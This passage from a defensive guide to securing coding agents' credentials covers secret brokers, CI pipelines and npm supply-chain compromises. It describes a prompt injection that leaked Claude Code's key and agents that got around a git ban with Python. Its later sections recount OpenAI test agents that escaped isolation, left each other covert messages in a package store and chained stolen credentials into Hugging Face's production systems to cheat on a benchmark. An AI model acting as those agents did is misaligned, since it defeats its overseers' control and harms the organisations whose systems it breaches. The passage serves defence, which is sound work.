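| Push proxy | Its own access to the proxy | Add commits to one branch | Anything except code |

### Terok's four barriers

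Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement. Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, relies on barriers outside the agent. Its developers at first expected one barrier, an isolated workspace, to be enough, and then added three more:

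- The agent works in a container, a closed-off part of the computer where it can install and run whatever it likes.
- A firewall blocks outgoing connections except to destinations that the user or a prepared list allows.
- A git gateway gives each task its own copy of the repository. The agent can push anything to that copy, and the user decides what to forward to the real one.
- A vault outside the container holds the keys and inserts them into outgoing requests. If the computer has a suitable security chip, Terok uses it to encrypt them.

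Terok doesn't try to forbid particular commands. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by performing the same operations from a Python script.

The design treats the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. It assumes that the user's computer, its operating system, the container software and the barriers work as intended. It doesn't cover an agent that escapes from its container, an intruder who already controls the computer or a dishonest model provider. Escape is a realistic worry, since the ARTEX agent that broke into WorkOS had first escaped from its test environment. Terok can run the agent in a small virtual machine for stronger isolation, but this option is still experimental.

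The gateway also depends on the user checking the agent's code, which Vyskočil and colleagues admit is hard, especially if the agent is hiding something. They report no tests of Terok against attacks, so the case for it rests on its design.

### A gap between two tools

Claude Code's GitHub Action runs Anthropic's agent inside a project's build pipeline, for example to review code or answer bug reports. The agent's program needs a model key, and the pipeline may hold other secrets. Anthropic had sandboxed the tool that runs commands and removed the secrets from its environment. In June 2026 Microsoft reported that the file-reading tool ran outside this sandbox and could open a system file containing the main program's environment variables, including the model key.

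A stranger could therefore plant instructions in a bug report that made the agent read and publish the key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, the planted text also got past the model's tendency to refuse to reveal a key and GitHub's filter for recognisable keys. Microsoft told Anthropic about the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which does not open several sensitive system files.

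Blocking access to particular files protects a key only if nobody finds another file or tool that exposes it. Moving the key out of the workspace would protect it from all of the agent's tools at once. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that did this. Each agent sends its model requests to a small separate program running beside it, which adds the key and forwards each request to Anthropic. The developers chose this design after an audit found credentials scattered through startup and settings files.

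### Tests of two brokers

Microsoft's researchers found the flaw only after giving an AI model the system's source code. The model had already spent an hour examining the running system without the code and found nothing. The broker test that Kenney and colleagues published in September 2026 also relied on examination from the outside, so its good results deserve some caution.

The researchers tested Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product, in two experiments. One gave the agent's code access to GitHub and the other to FRED, a service for economic statistics. Across both, they ran 16 checks whose expected results they had set in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code held no key. They searched 20 environment variables and 12 common storage locations and found no credential. They also sent requests to three websites that send back what they receive, and none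 had received the key.

All 16 checks gave the expected result, but Kenney and colleagues didn't compare the vault with another broker or with keys stored in the workspace, and they didn't have anyone try to defeat it. Even if the checks had been 16 independent, randomly chosen attacks, and all had failed, that would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 17%, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. The researchers say the sample is too small to estimate rates. They didn't test redirected requests or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. The three websites weren't approved to receive the key, so those checks don't show whether the vault would remove a key from a reply.

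One connection failed because FRED requires the key in the web address, but the vault had put it in a header. Nothing leaked, though a team with a deadline might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the agent's settings.

Jin and colleagues compared their prototype broker with two arrangements that gave the agent its key directly. Their scripted tests included prompts asking the agent to reveal the key. For web requests, the key leaked in every trial with the direct arrangements and in none with the broker. For remote logins, no arrangement leaked a key, so that part couldn't show a benefit. In a separate speed test, the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, too little to notice.

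The experiment also included attempts to misuse the keys, such as sending requests to a forbidden host. Every attempt failed, even with the direct arrangements, so the experiment gives no evidence that a broker prevents misuse. It does support the claim that a broker prevents disclosure.

### The confused deputy

The main weakness of a broker is that an agent that can't read a key can still ask the broker to do something harmful with it. This is a case of the confused deputy problem, which Hardy described in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

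A confused deputy involves a user U, a deputy D and an action a, such that

a is not among U's permissions, a is among D's permissions, and U's request causes D to perform a.

The price list from the bookshop's supplier might contain a hidden instruction to sell a best-seller for one cent. The supplier isn't allowed to change the shop's prices, but the broker is. If the best-seller is one of the 40 books, the agent's request passes every check in the list above. The broker then adds the key and forwards the request, and the change appears in the log as a routine correction.

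*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats confused deputy attacks as a separate threat from token theft. A broker is a good defence against theft because a copied placeholder is useless outside the workspace. That doesn't help against a confused deputy attack, where the attacker gets the agent to misuse the credential from inside the workspace and so doesn't need a copy.

Chains of agents make the problem worse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that it only had permission to read. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can check who is calling but not whether the request came from a stranger's email. A broker could prevent this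 if every request carried the limits of the original task and no agent could widen them.

Kenney and colleagues also rated several threats with and without a vault, on a scale that goes up to 25. With the vault, they lowered the rating from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, but only from 25 to 12 for planted instructions and from 20 to 15 for a credential with too many permissions. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Because the raters sell such a vault, the small improvement they gave for excess permissions is more believable.

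The broker therefore needs the same restrictions as a credential the agent holds itself, including narrow permissions, a time limit and approval for destructive requests. It can also apply rules that the service behind it doesn't offer. For the price correction, it could refuse any change over 30%. A planted instruction could then take at most $6 off a $20 book, instead of $19.99.

Such a rule stops only the harm that somebody anticipated. For this task, it would be better if the agent worked out all 40 corrections and showed them to an employee, and the broker then accepted only those 40 changes. The employee would spend a few minutes reading the list, and text planted later couldn't add another change.

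### The broker as a target

A broker holds many keys in one place, and Jin and colleagues call theirs a high-value target. Suppose, for illustration, that the bookshop has 20 keys, each in its own workspace and each with a 10% chance of leaking in a year. It would lose two keys a year on average, but if the leaks are independent, it would almost never lose all 20 in the same year. Moving the keys to a broker with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in would reduce the average to 0.2 keys a year. But a single break-in would expose all 20, and keys that look harmless separately may open production together.

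Intruders have broken into stores of this kind. On 1 June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored there, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't show whether the intruders took or used every secret.

The bookshop can reduce the damage by running separate brokers for development and production, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the other's keys. A broker can also fetch keys when requests need them instead of storing them. Docker's sandboxes use a similar proxy, which can fetch keys from a password manager or Amazon's secret store. An intruder who controls the broker could still fetch the keys the same way, but a stolen backup of the broker's files would contain only references to them.

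The broker's rules need as much protection as its keys. If the rules are in a repository that the agent can edit, the agent could give itself permission to issue refunds in the same push that corrects a price. An employee should make any changes to the rules from an account that no agent uses.

Removing a key from the broker doesn't cancel it. OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from its vault doesn't revoke the original with its issuer or stop a session that is already running. If the bookshop suspects misuse, someone has to cancel the key with the service that issued it and end the agent's session.

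## Preventing production access through code and the build pipeline

The bookshop's push proxy lets its agent add commits to one branch and do nothing else. The branch contains no customer records, but other programs soon run the agent's code, and they have credentials that the agent doesn't. One of these programs is the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and deploys code, which usually has a key to the live servers. If the pipeline runs the agent's code in a job that can read that key, the code can read it too. Someone with a token that can only write code could then use the key to reach the live servers.

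The table used to compute a credential's reach includes one more row for this case. The requirement is control of the code a job runs, and the gain is every credential the job can use.

### From a commit to the live shop

At the bookshop, a change passes through five stages, and the credentials around it get stronger along the way.

| Stage | What happens | Credentials within the code's reach | Does authority increase? |
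|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The agent adds code to its branch | The agent's own | No |
| Test | The pipeline runs the new code | The job's token for the repository, and any secrets the tests use | Yes |
| Merge | The code joins the main branch | None, since nothing runs yet | No, but later jobs now trust the code |
| Deployment | A release job puts the code on the live servers | The deployment password | Yes |
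| Live operation | The shop's program serves customers | The program's access to the customer database | Yes |

Teams easily overlook the increase at the test stage, which comes before anyone has read the code. It was the weak point at Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects.

### The 2025 Nx compromise

Nx's maintainers publish their packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. On 26 August 2025 intruders published malicious versions there. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, gives the maintainers' account of how they did it:

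1. Nx had a pipeline job that checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a repository. The job pasted each title into a command, so when an intruder opened a pull request with commands in its title, the job ran them.
2. The job used a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs a job with the permissions of the repository that receives the proposal. Nx still had an old GitHub default that gave every job a token with write access, and the intruder's commands copied that token.
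3. With the token, the intruder created a new branch, replaced a pipeline script there with a malicious one, and started the publishing job on that branch.
4. The publishing job had access to Nx's npm token. The malicious script sent the token to the intruder, who used it to publish infected packages without going through the pipeline at all.

The maintainers had heard about the flaw in step 1. The advisory in OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* says they didn't see how it could expose a secret, because the title-checking job had none. They removed the faulty job from their main branch, but *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that it remained on an outdated branch, and that the intruder targeted that branch with the pull request.

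The packages stayed on npm for about four hours. During installation, each one ran a script that searched the machine for credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories. Panther reports that two days later an attacker used the stolen GitHub credentials to make thousands of private repositories public.

The one critical mistake Strumpflohner names is that anyone who got into the repository could publish to npm. Nx already required an owner to approve every pull request, but that didn't help because the malicious script ran from a branch that nobody had to approve.

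### Five controls, in order

A team can stop a change from picking up stronger credentials at each stage. For the bookshop, the controls would be:

1. The agent writes only to its own branch. It also can't start release jobs, since the Nx intruder needed only a new branch and a way to start the publishing job on it.
2. Someone other than the author approves each change before it joins the main branch. Any later commit cancels the approval, so that nobody can add code after the review. The approver's credentials must be out of the agent's reach, because some of the agents in Lim and Neo's experiment used a colleague's account when they found its key.
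3. Changes to pipeline definitions need a stricter approval, for example from one of two named engineers. The same applies to the scripts that the pipeline runs and to the list of approvers.
4. Code that nobody has approved runs without secrets, with a read-only token and on a machine that the pipeline then throws away. This includes the agent's own code. An agent that works inside the pipeline needs the same treatment if it reads text from strangers, as the flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action showed.
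5. The platform releases deployment credentials only to approved code from a protected branch. The platform itself has to check the branch. A condition in the pipeline file is not enough, because an intruder can delete it on another branch.

Either the fourth or the fifth control would have stopped the Nx intruder. With a read-only token, the commands in the pull request title couldn't have created a branch. If the npm token had been available only to the main branch, the publishing job would have run the malicious script, but the script couldn't have obtained the token.

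The second control, review by someone else, protects against a thief who has an engineer's account only if that engineer can't approve work they assigned to the agent. The engineer's own review may catch the agent's mistakes, but a thief using the account could both assign the task and approve the work.

Since February 2023, GitHub has given jobs in new repositories read-only tokens by default, but it left older repositories such as Nx's unchanged. In June 2026, it changed its standard tool for fetching code so that jobs with commonly exploited triggers no longer fetch a stranger's code unless the owner allows it. Owners can also now forbid those triggers or limit who may start a job.

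### Trusted publishing

For a team that publishes packages, production includes the machines of everyone who installs them. The same five controls apply, with the publishing credential in place of the deployment password. Until recently that credential was usually a stored npm token.

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. A package's maintainers tell npm which repository and pipeline file may publish it. When that pipeline runs, it obtains a short-lived identity token, as a job does when it signs in to Amazon's cloud, and npm accepts the package if the identity matches.

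Within a day of the Nx attack, npm had turned off publishing with tokens for all Nx packages and moved them to trusted publishing, according to StepSecurity. Nx also began requiring a person to confirm each release with a second factor, such as a security key.

That extra step matters because trusted publishing verifies the pipeline's identity but doesn't check that the pipeline is running the code the maintainers intended. An intruder who gets malicious code into a job authorized to publish can release it under the project's real identity.

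### The TanStack compromise

This happened to TanStack, a collection of libraries for building websites, on 11 May 2026. Its maintainer Tanner Linsley explained the attack in a report preserved in traeai's *Postmortem*.

The intruder opened a pull request that morning. TanStack had a job that built the code in each pull request to measure how much it would enlarge TanStack's packages. The job's author had seen the danger and given it read-only permissions. But the job also saved a cache, a store of downloaded packages that makes the next run faster, and GitHub saves caches with a separate internal token that those permissions don't control. The intruder's code put malicious files in the cache. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the intruder removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

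Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release job started and loaded the malicious files from the same cache. The malicious code read the job's identity token from the computer's memory and used it to send packages directly to npm. The job's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. In about six minutes, npm received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that npm accepted them through TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing arrangement and that nobody had altered the publishing job.

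An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes later. Linsley attributes the quick detection partly to luck, because the broken tests drew attention and a more careful intruder might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Preventing release jobs from using the cache of unapproved jobs would have stopped the attack, and GitHub has restricted such caches since June. TanStack could also have separated building from publishing, so that only a small final job could obtain the identity token. This would have helped less, because the malicious files could still have altered the packages before the final job received them.

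The other remedy is to require a person to approve what the pipeline publishes. Under staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, a pipeline can upload a package to a waiting area, and a maintainer then releases it with a second factor. npm refuses this final approval from any pipeline identity or access token (Private DevOps, 2026). Maintainers should also turn on the stage-only setting, because without it a compromised job can publish directly.

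With that setting, TanStack's intruder could have uploaded 84 versions but released none of them. The second factor proves only that a person is present, so a maintainer who had just merged a fix might still have expected new versions and approved them without looking inside. Inspecting the packages would have revealed the problem, since each contained an unexplained file of about 2.3 megabytes.

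### npm's token rules

Stored tokens still exist on npm, but GitHub, which owns the registry, has restricted them in several steps since late 2025:

| Way of publishing | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Classic token | Revoked on 9 December 2025 |
| Login from a developer's machine | The session lasts two hours |
| Granular token with write access | Needs a second factor by default and lasts at most 90 days |
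| Granular token that skips the second factor | Can still publish, but can't manage accounts, packages or teams |
| Trusted publishing | Uses no stored token |

GitHub first planned to give granular npm tokens a lifetime of seven days, according to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. CircleCI's *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* instead lists seven days as the default and 90 as the maximum.

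Tokens that skip the second factor are the most dangerous, and they exist because an automated job can't touch a security key. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that someone who stole one could previously create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package. Cancelling the stolen token would not have undone either. Both actions now require a person with a second factor. In January 2027, GitHub aims to limit these tokens to reading private packages and uploading new ones to the waiting area.

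A team that publishes automatically should move to trusted or staged publishing before then. The bookshop's agent doesn't need an npm token with write access.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The rules changed because of self-spreading malware. In September 2025 the first version of Shai-Hulud began copying itself between npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, it collected the npm tokens on the machine and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, exposing everyone who installed them. Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub removed 500 packages. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that René-Corail of GitHub said the attacks could have gone on endlessly without the removals.

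The TanStack attack was part of a 2026 campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. Its packages also searched for other packages each victim maintained. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports more than 170 compromised packages on npm and PyPI, Python's equivalent registry, on that day alone.

Eight days later, intruders used one maintainer's npm account to infect AntV, a family of charting tools. Snyk (2026) describes a 22-minute burst of automated publishing. The security company Socket found 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in this wave, though other counts differ slightly. Corgea (2026) cites Socket's total for the whole campaign as 1,055 versions of 502 packages. Shah reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again* that the malware also used stolen GitHub tokens to create more than 2,700 repositories.

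Some victims of the TanStack attack had valuable credentials of their own, including a developer at Nx. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that the intruders used that developer's machine to get into Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor. A GitHub employee installed the malicious version, and the intruders then gained access to 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*.

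Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another. The malware ran on its build servers within two minutes of the first TanStack release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced the leaked credentials but missed one, which belonged to an automated delivery account. Three days later an intruder used it to start copying all the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices and took credentials from code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone reached production or user data. These are the companies' own findings, though an outside firm, Mandiant, supported Grafana Labs'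 conclusion that nobody had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

| Compromise | Credential taken | What it opened | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | A job's write token, then an npm token | Publishing Nx's packages | Read-only tokens for unapproved code, or an npm token reserved for the main branch |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Developers' npm tokens | Publishing each developer's packages | A second factor for every release |
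| TanStack, May 2026 | A release job's short-lived identity | Publishing 42 packages | Separate caches, or staged publishing |
| AntV, May 2026 | A maintainer's npm account | Publishing more than 300 packages | Staged publishing, unless the intruder also had the second factor |
| Grafana Labs, May 2026 | A delivery account's credential | Copying every repository | Short-lived credentials, each for a few repositories |

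Teams that only install packages can protect themselves too. GitHub's Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before automatically proposing an update, except for security fixes. Researchers spotted the malicious TanStack packages within 20 minutes and npm removed the Nx ones within hours, so a three-day wait would probably have avoided both. Version 12 of npm also blocks packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them. The bookshop should apply both rules to its agent, which may install a package without anyone noticing.

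### When agents write more than people can read

Human approval is the second of the five controls, and it takes a lot of reviewers' time when agents write most of the code. At an assumed ten minutes each, reviewing 2,300 pull requests would take one person nearly ten working weeks. Grafana Labs' engineers reviewed that many in a single critical repository during the company's clean-up, looking for unauthorised changes, and the company froze non-critical code changes for more than a week.

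Suppose the bookshop's agents propose 60 changes a day. Reading each for ten minutes would take ten hours. A reviewer could instead read only the changes to sensitive files, such as pipeline definitions, installation scripts, the list of outside packages, and the code that handles sign-ins. If six changes a day touch those files, the reviewer can spend half an hour on each and finish in three hours.

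To compare the two policies, assume that a ten-minute review catches 40% of harmful changes and a half-hour review catches 80%. Let p be the share of harmful changes that touch a sensitive file. Then

harmful changes missed by a quick review of everything = 0.6, and

harmful changes missed by a careful review of sensitive files = 1 − 0.8p.

The limited review is better only when p is greater than 0.5. It misses 28% of harmful changes if p is 0.9 and 84% if p is 0.2. The detection rates are invented, but a team could measure its own by planting harmless faults in some changes.

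The Nx and TanStack cases give some support for concentrating review on sensitive files, since both intruders got in through a badly written pipeline definition. Neither case shows that reading more code would have helped, because the malicious code was never merged into the main branch and a reviewer who read every merged change would have missed it. Nx's owners already had to approve every pull request, which suggests that the reviewer of a pipeline definition needs knowledge of how pipelines fail as well as time to read it.

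Masiero's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has considered reducing the number of proposals instead, by accepting pull requests only from people it has invited. That would not help the bookshop, whose proposals come from its own agents. The bookshop also shouldn't relax the review for changes that seem to come from a familiar agent, because anyone can type any name into a commit. TanStack's intruder used the name "claude" on the malicious commit.

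Limited review can miss dangerous changes because even ordinary files can do harm in production. If the whole bookshop runs as one program with access to the customer database, a few lines in the search page's code could copy every customer's address. To cover this risk, the list of sensitive files would have to include the whole program.

The bookshop can reduce the amount of code that needs careful review by limiting what each file can reach. If the search page runs as a separate program that can read only the book catalogue, a harmful change there can't expose customer records, so a quick review is enough. Test files can also have a lighter review if the tests run without secrets and share nothing with the release job. The engineers can then spend most of their review time on the code that handles addresses and payments, and on the pipeline itself.

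## How limited credentials have been combined to reach production

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. None of the credentials they started with opened those systems. The agents combined those credentials with software flaws and with credentials they found along the way, until they could administer whole groups of Hugging Face's servers.

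Most of the evidence comes from the two companies. OpenAI published a technical report in August and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its main findings. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the victim's own timeline. Redwood Research and METR investigated how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They did not examine June's events or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI and its advisers.

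The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Some of the tasks may have had no honest solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

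### OpenAI's shared package credential

OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet access, so agents fetched software packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, and many test environments signed in to it with the same credential. In an inventory like the bookshop's, that credential's scope would have been something like "fetch software packages", which looks harmless.

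The credential also let agents leave files in Artifactory without exploiting any flaw. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board.

Artifactory also issued access tokens. On 26 June an agent found a flaw in the function that renews them, and used it with the shared credential to obtain an administrator's token. The shared credential was therefore a partial path, which the flaw completed. With the new token, agents created two administrator accounts of their own and later installed scripts that ran commands inside Artifactory. After that, cancelling the shared credential would not have been enough to shut them out.

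OpenAI had a chance to stop this early, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. But the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use made Artifactory fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account.

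### What removing the credential changed

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt copy with the faulty functions blocked. New research workloads no longer received the shared credential. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

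Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt copy of Artifactory came online, agents used it to reach a public website. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. The rebuilt copy still answered some requests from visitors who hadn't signed in, and on 9 July it issued them tokens valid for a year.

Removing the shared credential helped by denying agents administrator access to Artifactory for about a week. They tried to regain it using the anonymous tokens and failed, then succeeded on 13 July through a different flaw. But to attack Hugging Face they needed internet access more than administrator access, and the clean-up had cut off their internet access for only two days.

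Any outsider can use a service's anonymous access, so it adds to what every credential can reach, but an inventory of secrets won't list it. After cancelling a credential, a team should therefore also check what the service still allows without one.

### From exposed user tokens to 136 keys

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the site and posted the tokens on the message board. Agents also used leaked logins for other companies' services. According to GitGuardian, they relayed traffic through one such account and stored data in another. A leaked credential can help an intruder this way even if its owner has nothing worth stealing.

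A user token doesn't give access to Hugging Face's production systems, but it does allow uploading a dataset, which production servers then process automatically. An agent's dataset used a flaw in that processing to make a server return its environment variables, including cloud keys and a database password. Anyone can register an account and upload a dataset, so the tokens saved the agents a step, but getting one wasn't the main barrier.

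Later on 11 July the agents also ran commands on these servers, eventually in 41 of the programs that process datasets. From there they collected stronger credentials in Kubernetes, the system that runs Hugging Face's programs on groups of servers called clusters.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| User tokens | A public dataset | Uploading datasets for production servers to process |
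| Database password | A server's environment variables | Reading one internal database |
| A server's own cloud credentials | A cloud service that programs on the server could query | Signing in to the cluster as that server |
| Tokens for the storage software | The cluster's own token service | Starting programs anywhere in the cluster |
| 136 keys | One stored object in the cluster | The private network, the cluster connector and other services |
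| Private network key | The 136 keys | Parts of the internal network, including build systems |
| Connector credential | The 136 keys | Administering several clusters |
| Signing key | Among the stolen secrets | Creating valid identity tokens |

*Every credential was a read* (2026), by Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, reconstructs this chain from Hugging Face's timeline. It counts ten of the twelve steps as reading something, which is generous, since its own list labels only four as reads. But the list supports its broader point that the agents didn't have to break any sign-in check at Hugging Face, because they presented credentials that the systems were supposed to accept.

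An intruder can keep a credential that isn't enough on its own and use it later, as happened with the database password. The server revealed its environment variables, including the password, at 04:38 on 11 July. An agent signed in to the database at 19:59, six minutes after taking full control of a machine inside Hugging Face's network. A password valid for one hour would have expired by then, though the agents could probably have collected its replacement.

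For a while, one limit held against an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that had obtained temporary credentials for a single server. The cluster let the agent read that server's details but refused its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets. The main intrusion got past the same kind of limit by using a server's identity to request tokens for the storage software, which had much broader permissions.

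### Two accounts of the cluster access

The connector was an internal service for reaching Hugging Face's clusters. According to the passages Delinea quotes, Hugging Face had given it a single credential for all of them and put the connector's identity in the group with full administrator rights. The agent therefore gained full control of two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others the same way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, mentions only movement into "several internal clusters".

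OpenAI's summary is narrower than Hugging Face's version. It describes "administrator-equivalent access" to one connected cluster and the creation of a program with high privileges in another. In its detailed account, OpenAI adds that an agent used the connector credential to list about 54 destinations, and describes the resulting access as read-only. Later in that account, OpenAI reports that the agents had administrative access across multiple clusters within 13 hours, which is closer to Hugging Face's version.

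The accounts may differ because OpenAI described how the credential was used and Hugging Face described the rights it carried. A credential can carry full administrator rights even if its holder only reads a list. Neither company explains the difference. Hugging Face runs the clusters and can see their permission settings, so its account is the better guide to what the credential could do. For someone designing such a system, the rights matter more than how they were used, because the next intruder may use all of them.

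The losses were small for an intrusion this deep. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and read one internal database. According to Delinea, the only customer content they reached was five datasets of benchmark solutions. They also proposed a change to a private repository, which made the build pipeline run their code, but closed the proposal before anyone merged it. The small losses don't show that the design limited the damage, since a thief with the same credentials could have done much more. The agents were looking for test answers, and Delinea notes that they sent every destructive command to the cloud in a mode that only simulates it.

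### A leftover signing key and 956 secrets

While some agents were inside Hugging Face, others were still working on OpenAI's Artifactory. On 13 July they stole the private key it uses to sign tokens. Anyone with that key can forge a token that identifies them as an administrator. Permission settings don't limit them, and cancelling individual tokens doesn't help because they can quickly forge another.

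The agents left three things in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without signing in: the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model in a separate test found all three. They forged a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI didn't yet know about the theft, so it hadn't replaced the key in those six days.

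That day, agents also took build pipeline tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store. These included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents then gained full control of a cluster in the research environment. OpenAI says this activity did not affect customer data or contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

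### LastPass in 2022

Human intruders were combining partial routes into systems well before agents could. In August 2022, an intruder took over the laptop of a software engineer at LastPass, which sells a password manager, and got into the company's development environment. LastPass reported in March 2023 that the intruder copied source code, technical information and some internal secrets, but no customer data, because the company kept none there.

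Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined LastPass's British company about £1.2 million in December 2025. According to the regulator, the stolen secrets included encrypted credentials for LastPass's customer backups. LastPass believed the backups were safe because it kept the decryption keys elsewhere, in the password vaults of four senior employees.

The intruder then exploited a flaw in media software on the home computer of one of the four employees to install a program that recorded the employee's master password. That password opened both the employee's personal vault and the business vault, which held a cloud access key and the decryption key. Together with the information from the development breach, these keys were enough to copy backups that contained customers' details and their encrypted password vaults.

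The separation worked as LastPass intended, since the development breach alone didn't give access to the backups. But it barely delayed the intruder. LastPass gives 12 August as both the end of the first intrusion and the start of the activity that led to the backups. Replacing the stolen secrets might have prevented the second intrusion, but LastPass would have needed to do it within about a day. Instead, it declared the first incident closed, and the second continued until 26 October, partly because the intruder used an employee's valid credentials and was hard to distinguish from the employee.

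### What joined the pieces

The same few causes recur in these cases, and a reviewer can look for each of them before anything leaks.

| Cause | Where it mattered | What a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | OpenAI's package credential, Hugging Face's connector | The same fingerprint in several rows of the inventory, or a log in which many programs appear under one name |
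| Secrets stored together | Hugging Face's 136 keys, OpenAI's 956 secrets, the LastPass employee's vault | One permission or password that opens many unrelated secrets |
| Weaknesses in the issuer | Artifactory's renewal function, Hugging Face's cluster token service | Agents that can reach a service that issues credentials, or a minor identity that may request tokens for other identities |
| Information kept from an earlier breach | Artifactory's signing key, LastPass's stolen secrets | A closed incident after which some of the exposed secrets still work |
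| Agents exchanging what they find | The message boards in Artifactory | Any place where one agent can write and another can read |

Shared credentials and secrets stored together are the easiest to fix, because the team can see them in its own settings. Hugging Face could have given each cluster a separate connector credential, so that an intruder would have had to find each one. The bookshop's parcel program should be able to read only its own database password from the secret store. Security monitoring credentials need a separate store, because otherwise a break-in that exposes the other secrets may also let the intruder interfere with the alarms.

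Flaws in an issuer are harder to list because some have not been found yet. JFrog learned of the renewal flaw only when OpenAI reported it on 6 July. A reviewer can still add a row to the bookshop's table that assumes the issuer has a flaw. The row would require any valid token from the issuer and give every token the issuer can create. If the table then shows that a development credential can reach the customer records, the issuer should not serve both development and production.

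Intruders can reuse information from an earlier breach, so a team needs a stricter rule for when an incident is over. It should treat every secret the intruder could have read as stolen, including encrypted secrets and the private keys of any issuer involved, then replace them all and test that the old ones fail. It also has to search anywhere the intruder could have left copies, which in OpenAI's case included the package store.

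Exchange between agents matters because a group can reach more than its members could separately. Let R(S) be everything that somebody holding the set of credentials S can reach. If one agent starts with the set A and another with the set B, and they can pass credentials to each other, then together they reach

R(A ∪ B) ⊇ R(A) ∪ R(B).

Agents that combine their credentials can reach much more than they could separately. Suppose one of an online bookshop's agents sees the deployment password and another can use an employee's account to approve releases. Neither can change the live shop alone, but together they can. If 20 agents each hold a different credential, there are 190 pairs of credentials that no single agent could have tried.

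Redwood Research counts roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. They did not all need to be good at every step, because one agent found the 14 user tokens and agents in later tests could pick them up from the board. A review that examines each agent's workspace separately would miss this sharing. The bookshop should work out what all its agents can reach together, unless it has checked that they share no folder, package store, code branch or chat channel where they could leave each other messages.

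### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

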